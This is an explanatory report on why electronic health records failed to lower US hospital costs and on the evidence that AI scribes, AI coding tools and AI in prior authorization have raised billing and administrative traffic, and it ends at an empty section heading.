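An electronic record can prevent a repeat scan only if the next doctor can see it. Hospitals and vendors both had reasons to make sharing difficult, since patients are more likely to stay with a hospital if their records are hard to transfer, and hospitals are more likely to stay with a vendor whose software connects poorly with its rivals'. CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the rush to adopt electronic records after 2009 gave established vendors market power, and that the leading ones often protected it by obstructing connections to other systems or charging high fees for them, a practice called information blocking. Congress did not mandate data-exchange standards for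 software developers until 2016, and the final regulations followed in 2020.

Privacy law gave hospitals another reason, or an excuse, not to share records. Bronsoler and colleagues report concerns that organisations cite the federal privacy act, HIPAA, to avoid sharing data with competitors. They also describe work by Miller and Tucker, who found that each hospital that adopted electronic records made a neighbouring hospital 7 percent more likely to adopt them. This is presumably because a record is more useful when other hospitals can read it. Strict state privacy laws weakened this effect, and hospitals' adoption fell by about 24 percent in states that tightened their laws.

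These obstacles surely prevented some savings, but probably not the largest ones. RAND expected well over half of the efficiency savings to come from shorter hospital stays and less paperwork for nurses, which a hospital can achieve mostly with its own data. Avoiding duplicate tests, which depends most on sharing data, accounted for much less.

The other argument from incentives is that the providers who bought the software did not receive the savings. RAND had expected payers to collect most of them in the long run. *Financial effects of health information technology*, a systematic review, found roughly the reverse. Among articles that reported a financial benefit, most reported a gain for providers and a minority reported one for payers. Common sources of the gain included improved billing and lower spending on administration and drugs.

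Fee-for-service payment helps explain why insurers' bills did not fall. It explains much less about hospitals' own costs, because fixed DRG payments gave hospitals a good reason to use the software to shorten stays. Even where fee-for-service might have discouraged hospitals from eliminating profitable scans, no payment rule discouraged them from using fewer clerks to handle those scans.

### The cost of producing a bill

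*Administrative Costs Associated With Physician Billing and Insurance-Related Activities* (Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much clerical work remained after a hospital system had computerized. The system, in North Carolina, had installed a certified electronic health record in 2014. It employed more than 1,600 doctors and had more than 1,500 full-time staff in its billing organisation.

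Tseng and colleagues interviewed 27 administrators to map each step of billing, from scheduling the appointment to receiving the money. For each step, they multiplied the minutes it took by the cost per minute of the people who did it, then added a share of overhead. They also asked 34 doctors how long they spent on tasks that served only billing, such as answering coders' questions or obtaining prior authorization.

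| Type of visit | Time spent on billing | Total cost | Doctor's time | Share of professional revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 13 minutes | $20.49 | $6.36 | 14.5% |
| Emergency room, not admitted | 32 minutes | $61.54 | $10.97 | 25.2% |
| General hospital stay | 73 minutes | $124.26 | $13.29 | 8.0% |
| Outpatient surgery | 75 minutes | $170.40 | $51.20 | 13.4% |
| Inpatient surgery | 100 minutes | $215.10 | $51.20 | 3.1% |

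The last column compares the cost of billing for doctors' services with the revenue from those services, so it leaves out the hospital's separate bill. Billing for a primary care doctor with 4,860 visits a year costs $99,581 a year. Counting the entire cost of the new EHR as a billing cost, which surely attributes too much to billing, raises the cost per primary care visit to $32.52.

Studies from before certified EHRs put doctors' billing costs at 10 to 14 percent of revenue. The methods differ too much to show that costs rose, but the primary care figure does not suggest that they fell. Tseng and colleagues also found little obvious waste, such as duplicated tasks or expensive staff doing simple ones. The EHR could generate a bill automatically, but doctors still had to enter the documentation and codes it required, and many kinds of staff still had to handle the claim.

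They blame the variety of contracts and payment requirements among insurers. That is plausible, since billing in American primary care costs nearly four times as much as in Canada, but they did not measure the effect of this variety. Their model assumes that all insurers require similar documentation, so it can't show how much cheaper similar requirements would make billing. Their estimates also rely on how staff at one large organisation described their work, rather than on tracking actual bills. They consider the figures conservative. Smaller practices probably pay more per bill, and adding insurers' costs could more than double the total.

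Among the institutional causes, administrative complexity best explains why savings did not appear inside hospitals, because it kept thousands of people employed at work that software was supposed to reduce. But it applies only to administration, and leaves unexplained why hospitals did not save what RAND expected on nurses' time and lengths of stay, which depend little on the number of insurers.

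### Bad software, or software that only kept records

Perhaps the software was bad. CEPR describes the systems of the HITECH years as flawed and hard to use, with copied text that overloaded doctors with outdated information. *The effect of electronic health records adoption on patient visit volume* (Lam, Lee and Chen, 2016) followed eight eye doctors at a university clinic for four years after it adopted an EHR. They saw 16.9 percent fewer patients per session on average, with the same number of support staff, and by the final year none had returned to their old volume. The sample was tiny and the study had no comparison group, but four years seems a long time for doctors to still be learning the software.

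Poor design can't fully explain the missing savings, though. Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals' costs eventually fell in areas with plenty of IT skill, and vendors presumably sold much the same products there as elsewhere. Bad software was also partly a result of bad institutions. Hospitals bought it for the subsidy and for billing, so vendors had less reason to please the doctors who entered the data.

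A more basic explanation is that an electronic record stores information about patient care but does very little of the work. A nurse still has to turn the patient, change the dressing and record what she did. The software makes charts easier to find and prescriptions easier to read, which saves many people a few minutes at a time. The saved time cuts costs only if managers reorganize the work, as RAND had assumed they would.

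This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than any other. It fits the findings that the nursing workforce did not shrink, that transcriptionists' share of employment did, and that data entry slowed family doctors down. It applies both before and after the subsidies. It does not explain why the same kind of software saved money in some places but not in others.

### Waiting for hospitals to reorganize

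Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a general explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a versatile new technology must also invest in new procedures and retrain its staff. Statisticians count the labour and money that go into these investments but do not count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first, then rises when the investments begin to raise measured output, tracing the shape of a J.

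Suppose a hospital with 100 staff treats 1,000 patients a month, or 10 per worker. It installs new software and assigns 10 staff to redesign its procedures, leaving 90 to treat 900 patients. Measured productivity falls to 9 patients per worker because the measure leaves out the value of the redesign. When the redesign is complete, all 100 staff return to treating patients and treat 11 each. Measured productivity has then risen 22 percent from its low point, which overstates the real improvement of 10 percent over the old method.

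The dip may be especially long in healthcare. Bronsoler and colleagues note that errors during a transition can harm patients, which makes hospitals wary of changing how they work. In areas with IT skill, costs rose and then fell after three years, which looks very much like a J-curve. So do the reductions in mortality, which appeared only some years after adoption. The dip might also explain the lack of savings at the North Carolina billing office, since Tseng and colleagues conducted their interviews only two or three years after the new system arrived.

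But hospitals in other areas still had higher costs after six years, and the eye clinic had not recovered after four, so time alone was evidently not enough. The J-curve describes organisations that make the complementary investments, and many hospitals may never have made them, because they lacked skilled people or any pressure to change. Nearly all hospitals have now had certified records for about twelve years, and it is hard to tell whether an upturn is still to come or will never happen.

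### Better care that nobody counted

The final possibility is that electronic records did raise productivity by improving care, which the usual statistics don't measure. Bronsoler and colleagues describe a study of software that advises doctors on treatment. After hospitals adopted it, black patients with complicated diabetes were more likely to have surgery to restore the blood flow to a leg and less likely to have the leg amputated. A count of operations would show one procedure replacing another, but it would not measure the benefit to the patient of keeping the leg.

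These results and the fall in newborn deaths that Miller and Tucker estimated suggest that the official figures understate what the software achieved. But that understatement does not explain the missing savings, because Medicare can accurately measure what it pays.

### If the technology does the work itself

If software could write the note, prepare the claim and answer the patient's messages without anyone typing, the strongest explanation for why hospitals' costs have not fallen, that the software only recorded work, would no longer hold for those tasks. Clumsy screens would also matter less. The Meaningful Use conditions were attached to a subsidy for electronic records and need not apply to other products. Documentation rules would remain, but a hospital could satisfy them using little of its doctors' time.

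Fixed DRG payments and similar obstacles would still make it hard for lower hospital costs to reduce payers' bills. Hospitals would probably be more tempted to code intensively, since the limit on a thorough chart has always been the time it takes to write one. Record vendors would also keep some of their power. CEPR points out that other companies' AI tools now run on the vendors' platforms, so a vendor can hold back a rival's tool by restricting access to the chart, as far as the newer data-sharing rules allow.

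Administrative complexity would only partly limit the savings from AI. Much of the 13 minutes spent processing a primary care bill is clerical work that AI could do, so the cost of each bill could fall sharply even if no insurer simplified its rules. But if billing were cheaper, insurers would also be under less pressure to simplify them.

The need to reorganize is the hardest to judge. It is smaller when software can take over a whole job, as happened to some extent with transcription. If a tool did half of a nurse's tasks, the hospital would still have to divide the remaining tasks among fewer nurses to save money, and many hospitals did not manage that kind of change with electronic records.

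## What have AI scribes and coding tools done to doctors' time and to medical bills?

AI scribes do some of the typing that electronic records require of doctors, so they are an early test of whether software that does part of the work saves more than software that only records it. So far they have saved doctors a modest amount of time, and the practices and hospitals that use them have billed more.

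### From a conversation to a bill

The doctor switches on the scribe at the start of a visit, and it records and transcribes the conversation. A language model then picks out medical details, such as symptoms, diagnoses and drugs, and drafts a clinical note in the electronic record. The doctor should check the draft, correct it and sign it. Some products also suggest billing codes, according to *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, an analysis by the health data company Trilliant Health.

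Take the 70-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure again. Her doctor looks up her kidney results, wonders aloud whether to change a drug and decides to wait. If the doctor types the note in a hurry, she might write only that the diabetes is stable, which supports a level 3 visit. The scribe's draft includes the kidney results and the decision about the drug, so it may support level 4. The patient gets the same care either way, and the longer note is more accurate.

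Hospitals also use coding software to prepare their claims. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scans notes, lab results and the list of a patient's known problems, then proposes additional diagnoses to bill. Suppose a woman's haemoglobin is low after she gives birth. A human coder might miss the result in a long chart, but the software is much less likely to. It proposes anaemia from blood loss as a secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the admission. If the hospital bills for it, the admission can move into a higher-paying DRG. Scribes make the coding software more effective by giving it longer notes to search.

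AI scribes and coding tools spread quickly. Wennberg and colleagues cite an autumn 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital organisations, in which 60 percent were testing or using scribes and 45 percent were testing or using autonomous coding, which needs no human coder. Vendors advertise the tools as a way to raise hospitals' revenue. One promises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and another promises a five-to-one return on its coding software from the first day.

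### Sixteen minutes in eight hours

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. In that period, 1,809 of them got access to an AI scribe. The study compared the change in each adopter's working time with the change over the same months among colleagues without one.

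For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes (10 percent) writing documentation. Their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13.4 minutes, or 3 percent, presumably because they spent some of the saved time checking drafts or answering patients' messages. Their time in the record outside working hours did not fall measurably.

The averages conceal large differences between groups. In the table, an asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

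| Group of adopters | Documentation, minutes per 8 hours | All record time, minutes per 8 hours | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −16.0 | −13.4 | +0.49 |
| Primary care | −26.9 | −25.0 | +0.18* |
| Medical specialties | −12.5 | −9.9 | +0.67 |
| Surgical specialties | −7.0 | −2.8* | +0.37* |
| Fully trained doctors | −13.3 | −8.2 | +0.24* |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −27.6 | −39.3 | +1.94 |
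| Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits | −27.3 | −21.3 | +1.02 |

Only about a third of adopters used the scribe in at least half their visits. They saved the most time, but the others might not save as much by using it more, since clinicians who find a scribe helpful are more likely to keep using it.

At four of the five systems, clinicians also chose whether to have a scribe. If a doctor gets one because she is about to take on more patients, her extra visits will wrongly appear in the comparison as an effect of the scribe.

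Randomized trials avoid that problem by assigning the scribes at random, and their results are about as modest. Rotenstein and colleagues describe a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two products with ordinary note-writing at a single health system. One product cut documentation time by 9.5 percent, and the other made no significant difference. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026), which summarizes the trial, reports that both products improved some measures of burnout but also produced clinically significant inaccuracies. A second trial found that doctors spent less time in the record overall, but it showed no reduction in work outside working hours once the researchers excluded a few extreme cases.

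Earlier studies at single institutions found larger effects. In two that Rotenstein and colleagues cite, doctors spent 16 and 20 percent less time on notes per appointment, and in one of these, after-hours work fell by 30 percent. Effects in medicine often shrink when researchers test them at more sites or with better controls. The trial result of 9.5 percent is very close to the 10 percent from the five systems.

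The newest results fit the same range. In a study covered by *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026), clinicians who used scribes spent modestly less time documenting but produced longer notes. At Jefferson Health, a hospital system, scribes cut the time spent on records after hours by 16.6 percent at best, according to *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026). Nurse practitioners and similar staff there saved 2.5 times as much time per day as doctors, which matches the pattern in the table.

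AI scribes appear to reduce burnout more than they save time. Trilliant Health cites a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems in which the share with signs of burnout fell from 51.9 percent before they got a scribe to 38.8 percent after 30 days with one. If less exhausted doctors stay in practice longer, the country will have more doctors than it otherwise would, an effect that a study lasting a few months cannot detect. But that gain would come from longer careers rather than from doctors getting more done per hour.

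### What the clinicians did with the time

The five systems are a real-world version of the earlier example of a doctor who saves 15 minutes a day. None required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe, and clinicians who adopted one saw an average of 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7 percent.

That is more than it seems, because academic doctors spend much of the week on teaching and research. Adopters started with about 28 visits a week. If each visit took half an hour, they saw patients for 14 hours a week and saved about 23 minutes in total. Half an extra visit would use 15 of those minutes, so by this rough calculation, clinicians turned well over half of the saved time into appointments. The weak point is that primary care clinicians saved far more time than specialists but had no measurable increase in visits.

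Rotenstein and colleagues also estimated that a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician from office visits, at Medicare's 2025 rates. They suggest that this could come from more visits, or from more visits billed at levels 4 and 5. Half a visit a week is about two a month, so the extra revenue is $79 per extra visit. An ordinary office visit brings in at least that much, so the additional visits could account for all the extra revenue. The margin of error is wide enough that some higher coding could also have contributed.

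### More visits, and more billed per visit

A study at one of the five systems, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), points more clearly towards higher billing. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. According to UCSF, the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 5.8 percent more RVUs per week and saw 2.8 percent more patients than those who did not.

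Dividing one increase by the other gives the change in RVUs per visit:

1.058 ÷ 1.028 ≈ 1.03

So about half of the gain came from seeing more patients, and the other half from billing about 3 percent more for each visit.

The extra 3 percent could come from at least three changes. A doctor who used to bill level 3 for complex visits might now have the notes to bill level 4. She might do more in each visit, such as removing a suspicious mole, because she is no longer behind on her typing. Or she might see more new patients, whose visits score higher than those of existing patients. Each change would raise total RVUs in the same way, and Holmgren acknowledged that his team could not tell whether doctors were providing more services or coding differently. Finding out would require comparing recordings of visits with the bills, or comparing how much doctors did at each visit before and after.

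UCSF also reports that insurers denied the same share of claims from adopters as from other doctors, and takes this as a sign that the AI-drafted notes met insurers' standards. The equal denial rate is weak evidence that the coding was right, because a visit billed as level 4 that should have been level 3 can easily pass an insurer's automatic checks.

The study covers a single health system and doctors who volunteered. And its estimate of the money is much lower than some others:

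| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues, five systems, office visits at Medicare rates | $2,008 |
| UCSF, all RVUs at Medicare rates | $3,044 |
| One health system cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute | $12,048 |
| A scribe vendor's advertised figure | $13,000 |

*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) is the source of the third figure and reports that one health system collected $1,004 more per provider per month. Private insurers pay more than Medicare for the same codes, which would explain part of the gap. The rest is probably selection bias, because vendors advertise their best customers and health systems that gained little have less reason to publicize their results.

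These sums are small relative to national health spending. If each of the roughly one million practicing doctors billed $3,044 more, the total would be about $3 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of that spending. At $13,000 each, it would be about 0.25 percent.

At this stage, whether AI scribes and billing tools raise or lower costs matters more than by how much. The Peterson Health Technology Institute is a useful source on this because it evaluates health technology but neither pays medical bills nor collects on them. It had earlier found that digital tools for diabetes did not lower the total cost of care, according to KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026). In April, the institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) described high expectations among hospitals, insurers and policymakers that AI would reduce administrative waste.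 By October, according to Bruce, the institute had concluded that scribes and billing tools were raising healthcare costs.

### Anaemia without transfusions

The most contested claims are about hospital admissions, where adding one diagnosis can raise the payment far more than billing a visit at a higher level. Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, which together cover about one in three Americans, published two analyses of hospital coding in 2026 through their national association.

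In the March analysis, Wennberg and colleagues examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025, including only the kinds of admission for which the DRG payment is higher when the hospital records a complication. The share of these admissions with a recorded complication rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals where coding changed most, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the other hospitals.

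To find out whether the patients were really sicker, Wennberg and colleagues studied anaemia after childbirth, because doctors often treat severe cases with a blood transfusion, which shows up in the claims. They separated hospitals where the diagnosis had grown by more than 30 percent from the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
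| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Diagnoses at the fast-growing hospitals rose by 8.3 percentage points and transfusions by 0.4. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the hospitals were coding similar patients differently.

The fast-growing hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so many of them probably missed cases of anaemia in 2022. But catching up should have taken them only to around 8 percent, and they reached 12. The other hospitals may still miss a third of their cases, though nobody has shown it. Transfusions are also an imperfect test of whether the added diagnoses are real, because women with mild anaemia often need only iron. A hospital that started recording mild cases would report more anaemia without giving more blood. Those diagnoses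 would be correct, but the patients would cost hardly any more to treat.

An audit of charts is more damaging to the hospitals. One Blue Cross insurer examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the recorded rate of this anaemia had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria, which shows that the system's charts did not support much of the anaemia it billed for. The result can't be applied to hospitals in general, because the insurer chose one of the most extreme systems in the country and used its own obstetrician to help judge the cases.

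Maternity cases accounted for only $22 million of extra spending. Across all admissions, Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or just under 2 percentage points, to coding. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* puts the national total at roughly $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The outpatient figure is less certain because the method Wennberg and colleagues describe applies to inpatient claims.

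The September analysis covers a later period. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports the association's estimate that more intensive coding of hospital admissions cost Blue Cross companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial blockage rose by 55 percent and recorded cases of excess acid in the body by 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Here too, recorded anaemia rose while transfusions did not. According to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), the association noted that such diagnoses are easy for AI to find because software can often derive them from a single lab value.

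The $942 million over two years, spread across more than 100 million members, comes to less than $5 per person per year. Coding would have to grow much faster to become a main cause of rising premiums, but insurers expect that it will. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of health plans surveyed by the consultancy PwC put providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three forces that will push up costs in 2027. AJMC (2026) describes a report, drawing on actuaries at 27 plans, that ranks AI-enabled billing as the leading cost inflator for 2027. These are forecasts by people who set premiums, so the expectation of higher costs raises premiums even if it turns out to be wrong.

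### Was it the AI?

Neither Blue Cross analysis had data on which hospitals used AI. Both rely on the fact that coding became more intensive while many hospitals were buying the tools. Wennberg and colleagues list press releases from hospital systems announcing that they have adopted scribes, but do not test whether coding intensity rose faster at those systems than elsewhere. The insurers could make that comparison with claims data they already have.

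The timing is also weaker evidence for AI's role than it looks. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a period before significant AI adoption. But at the hospitals with the largest increases, the share of admissions with a recorded complication had already risen 4.7 percentage points by the third quarter of 2023, more than a third of the total increase. Hospitals were coding more intensively long before generative AI, as the 41 percent rise in highest-severity stays between 2011 and 2019 shows. Growth continued at a similar or slightly faster pace afterwards, so AI may have helped to sustain a trend that would otherwise have slowed as the easy gains ran out.

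The association's staff are more cautious in interviews than its headlines suggest. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, said that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were playing a role, according to Bot Mutiny. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said some of the change might be correct coding but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. Insurers have an interest in that conclusion because they pay these bills, and evidence of upcoding strengthens their position when they negotiate with hospitals or refuse claims.

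### Sicker patients or fuller records

Hospitals have the opposite interest. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated. It attributes the rise to an aging population with more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines, and the move of simple cases to outpatient clinics, which leaves hospitals with the harder ones. It also says that AI makes coding more accurate and that hospitals have legal duties and auditors to keep coding honest.

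The shift to outpatient care is surely real, and it would raise the average severity of admissions even if no patient were sicker. But it explains little about childbirth, which has not moved out of hospitals to a comparable extent. Ageing also does not explain why anaemia among new mothers tripled in three years at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

The association's main statistical evidence is that the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate the index from their patients' DRGs, so more intensive coding also raises it. The increase therefore can't show whether the patients or the coding changed.

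The association has a stronger case when it criticizes the insurers' own record. It cites a MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025, more than forty times the two-year Blue Cross estimate. It also complains that these plans, which describe their members as very sick when Medicare is paying, describe them as healthier when a hospital sends the bill. This is a good reason to distrust insurers' motives, but it isn't evidence about whether the new mothers were anaemic.

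Vendors and some analysts argue in defence that doctors used to under-record their work. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that vendors think their tools can correct years of under-documentation. HFMA (2026), the association of hospital finance managers, quoted an expert who interpreted the March results the same way.

Trilliant Health develops this argument with data on office visits at six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80 percent. Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems. It suggests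 that doctors used to underbill because of haste, poor coding habits or fear of prosecution, and that scribes now record what happened during the visit.

Trilliant's 2018 figures support the idea that coding was unreliable before AI. The share of established patients' visits billed at the higher levels ranged from 41 to 65 percent across the six systems. Patients differ between systems, but probably not enough to explain that range.

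We can't tell from these figures whether AI caused the increase, let alone whether it made coding more accurate. Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and its data end in 2024, when many doctors had only just started using scribes. Medicare also relaxed its documentation rules for office visits in January 2021, during the period studied, as Trilliant mentions. Trilliant's earlier work found that, across physicians' offices in general, the share of established patients' visits coded at level 4 rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without AI.

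Coding tools can also make bills too high without any conspiracy, as long as hospitals want the return that vendors advertise. Suppose every diagnosis a tool proposes is true, but the hospital bought it to find missing diagnoses that raise payment, and nobody configures it to look as hard for diagnoses that should be removed. The hospital then corrects the errors that lose it money and leaves the errors in its favor, so its bills as a whole become too high even though each change made them more accurate.

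According to Bot Mutiny, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate and that hospitals had failed to record them, but that some "clinically just don't really matter". This seems the best reading of the evidence on anaemia. A mother may really have low haemoglobin after a birth without it delaying her discharge.

### Why accurate coding also raises spending

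Even if all of the new coding were accurate and clinically important, insurers would pay more for the same care. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with pneumonia, of whom 30 have a serious complication. Its coders record only 20 of the complications. The insurer pays $10,000 for an ordinary case and $15,000 for a complicated one:

80 × $10,000 + 20 × $15,000 = $1,100,000

The hospital buys coding software, which finds the other ten:

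70 × $10,000 + 30 × $15,000 = $1,150,000

Spending rises by 4.5 percent, although the patients, nurses and drugs are the same as before. The two prices were set when ten of the 80 "ordinary" patients really had complications, so the $10,000 already covered part of the cost of treating complications. Although the hospital could rightly say of any single chart that it is finally getting what it was owed, it now collects twice for those ten patients, once through the higher code and again through an ordinary price that is too high for the patients who remain in that category.

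The insurer could restore the old total by cutting both prices by 4.3 percent, and some insurers have begun to reduce what they pay for the higher codes. Until prices change, however, more accurate coding raises bills, because hospitals look for underbilling. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said in September that AI will "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, but that he considers the long-term savings worth it (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

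Higher coding can also distort the statistics that a growth forecaster would use. If doctors bill more level 4 visits and the fee for a level 4 visit stays the same, a price index that tracks the fee for each level will show no inflation, so the extra revenue will look like extra output. By that measure, doctors with scribes at UCSF became 5.8 percent more productive. They saw 2.8 percent more patients, and the study could not determine how much of the remaining increase reflected more care.

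## What happens when hospitals and insurers both automate?

Doctors and hospitals use AI to document and bill more, while insurers are buying AI to check and refuse what they submit. Both sides use this software in disputes over the size of the bill after a visit, and often also over whether the insurer will grant prior authorization before treatment.

### Asking permission

A doctor wants a spine scan for a 70-year-old woman with back pain who has a Medicare Advantage plan. The practice first checks whether her plan requires approval for the scan. If it does, someone submits a form with notes showing, for example, that exercises and painkillers have not helped. The insurer checks that she is covered and compares the notes with its own definition of medical necessity. It then approves the request in full or in part, asks for more information, or refuses. After a refusal, the doctor can send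 the missing documents, argue the case by phone with a doctor who works for the insurer, or appeal. Each submission and the insurer's response to it make up one cycle.

Even the first step is hard. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 percent of those codes, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI). Only 40 percent of approval transactions are automated, and most of the rest go by phone or fax.

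Insurers put up with this because it saves them money. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. Some of the savings come from refusals and some from the paperwork itself. A doctor who expects an hour of paperwork may order something else, and refusal statistics don't count those cases.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent) in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Doctors and patients appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed. Some of the reversed refusals were probably mistakes, but in other cases the first request may simply have lacked a document.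 About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed, and some of them were very likely wrong.

Insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from 2 to 25 percent between insurers. These figures look worse than the earlier ones, but they cover more kinds of insurance and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that refusals rose between 2024 and 2025.

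### Cheaper messages, and more of them

PHTI estimates that one cycle of prior authorization costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or $60 to $80 in total. At $70 a cycle and one cycle per request, prior authorization costs about $119 a year for each Medicare Advantage member. A 5 percent saving on the national average of $15,474 in health spending per person would be $774. The comparison is rough, and 5 percent is the top of the range, but it suggests that insurers would keep prior authorization even if it became much more expensive to run.

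AI makes each message between providers and insurers cheaper, which gives both sides a reason to send more. Providers use it to fill in forms, draft arguments that a treatment is necessary and write appeals. Insurers use it to sort requests by difficulty and help reviewers decide.

Ignoring the nuisance that reviews cause, an insurer gains by reviewing a service if its price times the chance of refusal exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $45 and the insurer refuses 10 percent of requests, only services that cost more than $450 are worth reviewing. If AI halves the cost of a review, the threshold falls to $225, and the insurer has reason to require approval for many services that it used to cover without review.

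Providers face a similar calculation with appeals. They and their patients filed about 470,000 appeals in Medicare Advantage in 2024. If software can write an appeal for almost nothing, a hospital has little reason to leave any refusal uncontested. Contesting every refusal would mean nearly nine times as many appeals. A smaller share would probably succeed, because doctors presumably choose their stronger cases now.

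Suppose AI halves the cost of a $70 cycle to $35. A request that still takes one cycle becomes $35 cheaper. At two cycles the saving has gone, and at three the request costs $105. More generally, if AI cuts the cost of a cycle by a share *s*, the total rises once the number of cycles grows by a factor of more than

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If software halves the cost of each cycle, the number of cycles must double to cancel the saving, and if it cuts the cost by 90 percent, the number must grow tenfold. Better software therefore makes it harder for extra traffic to cancel the saving. This is reassuring, but it depends on the average cycle getting cheaper, and AI does little to shorten the telephone call between two doctors. If automated exchanges push more cases to that stage, the average cycle may not become much cheaper.

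Automation could also change payments for care by more than it saves on paperwork. At $70 each, processing 100 requests for a $1,000 scan costs $7,000, and halving that saves $3,500. If better-written requests turn four refusals into approvals, insurers pay $4,000 more for scans. The extra money is well spent if the four patients needed the scans.

### What the workshop heard

The main evidence that traffic is growing comes from a workshop that PHTI held in January 2026 for senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investors and federal agencies. Several participants said they had seen "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single request. One provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." Nobody published a count of messages, and because the workshop was closed and its speakers were kept anonymous,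 outsiders can't check who said what or how typical their experience was.

PHTI concludes that AI "has not reduced overall system-level costs", but its evidence supports only a weaker claim. It found no evidence that the average cost has fallen after including the price of the AI, and it says elsewhere that it is too soon to tell whether the investment will pay off.

Other evidence is just as indirect. Refusals rose by 7 percent at CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital system, in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*, but insurers could have refused more requests without using AI. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) says that reports of blanket refusals assisted by AI have increased, particularly in Medicare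 Advantage. That increase could reflect more refusals or more attention from journalists and lawyers.

Prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage had not surged by 2024. There were 1.7 per member in 2019, 1.8 in 2023 and 1.7 in 2024. But many of the AI tools arrived later, and a count of requests would miss any increase in the number of messages about each one.

Insurers have some incentive to use AI to remove friction, because they pay about two-thirds of the cost of each cycle, but they also profit from some of that friction. Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, went too far when she told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI this way. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that its members use AI responsibly and are simplifying prior authorization.

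### Paying for level 3 when the doctor bills level 4

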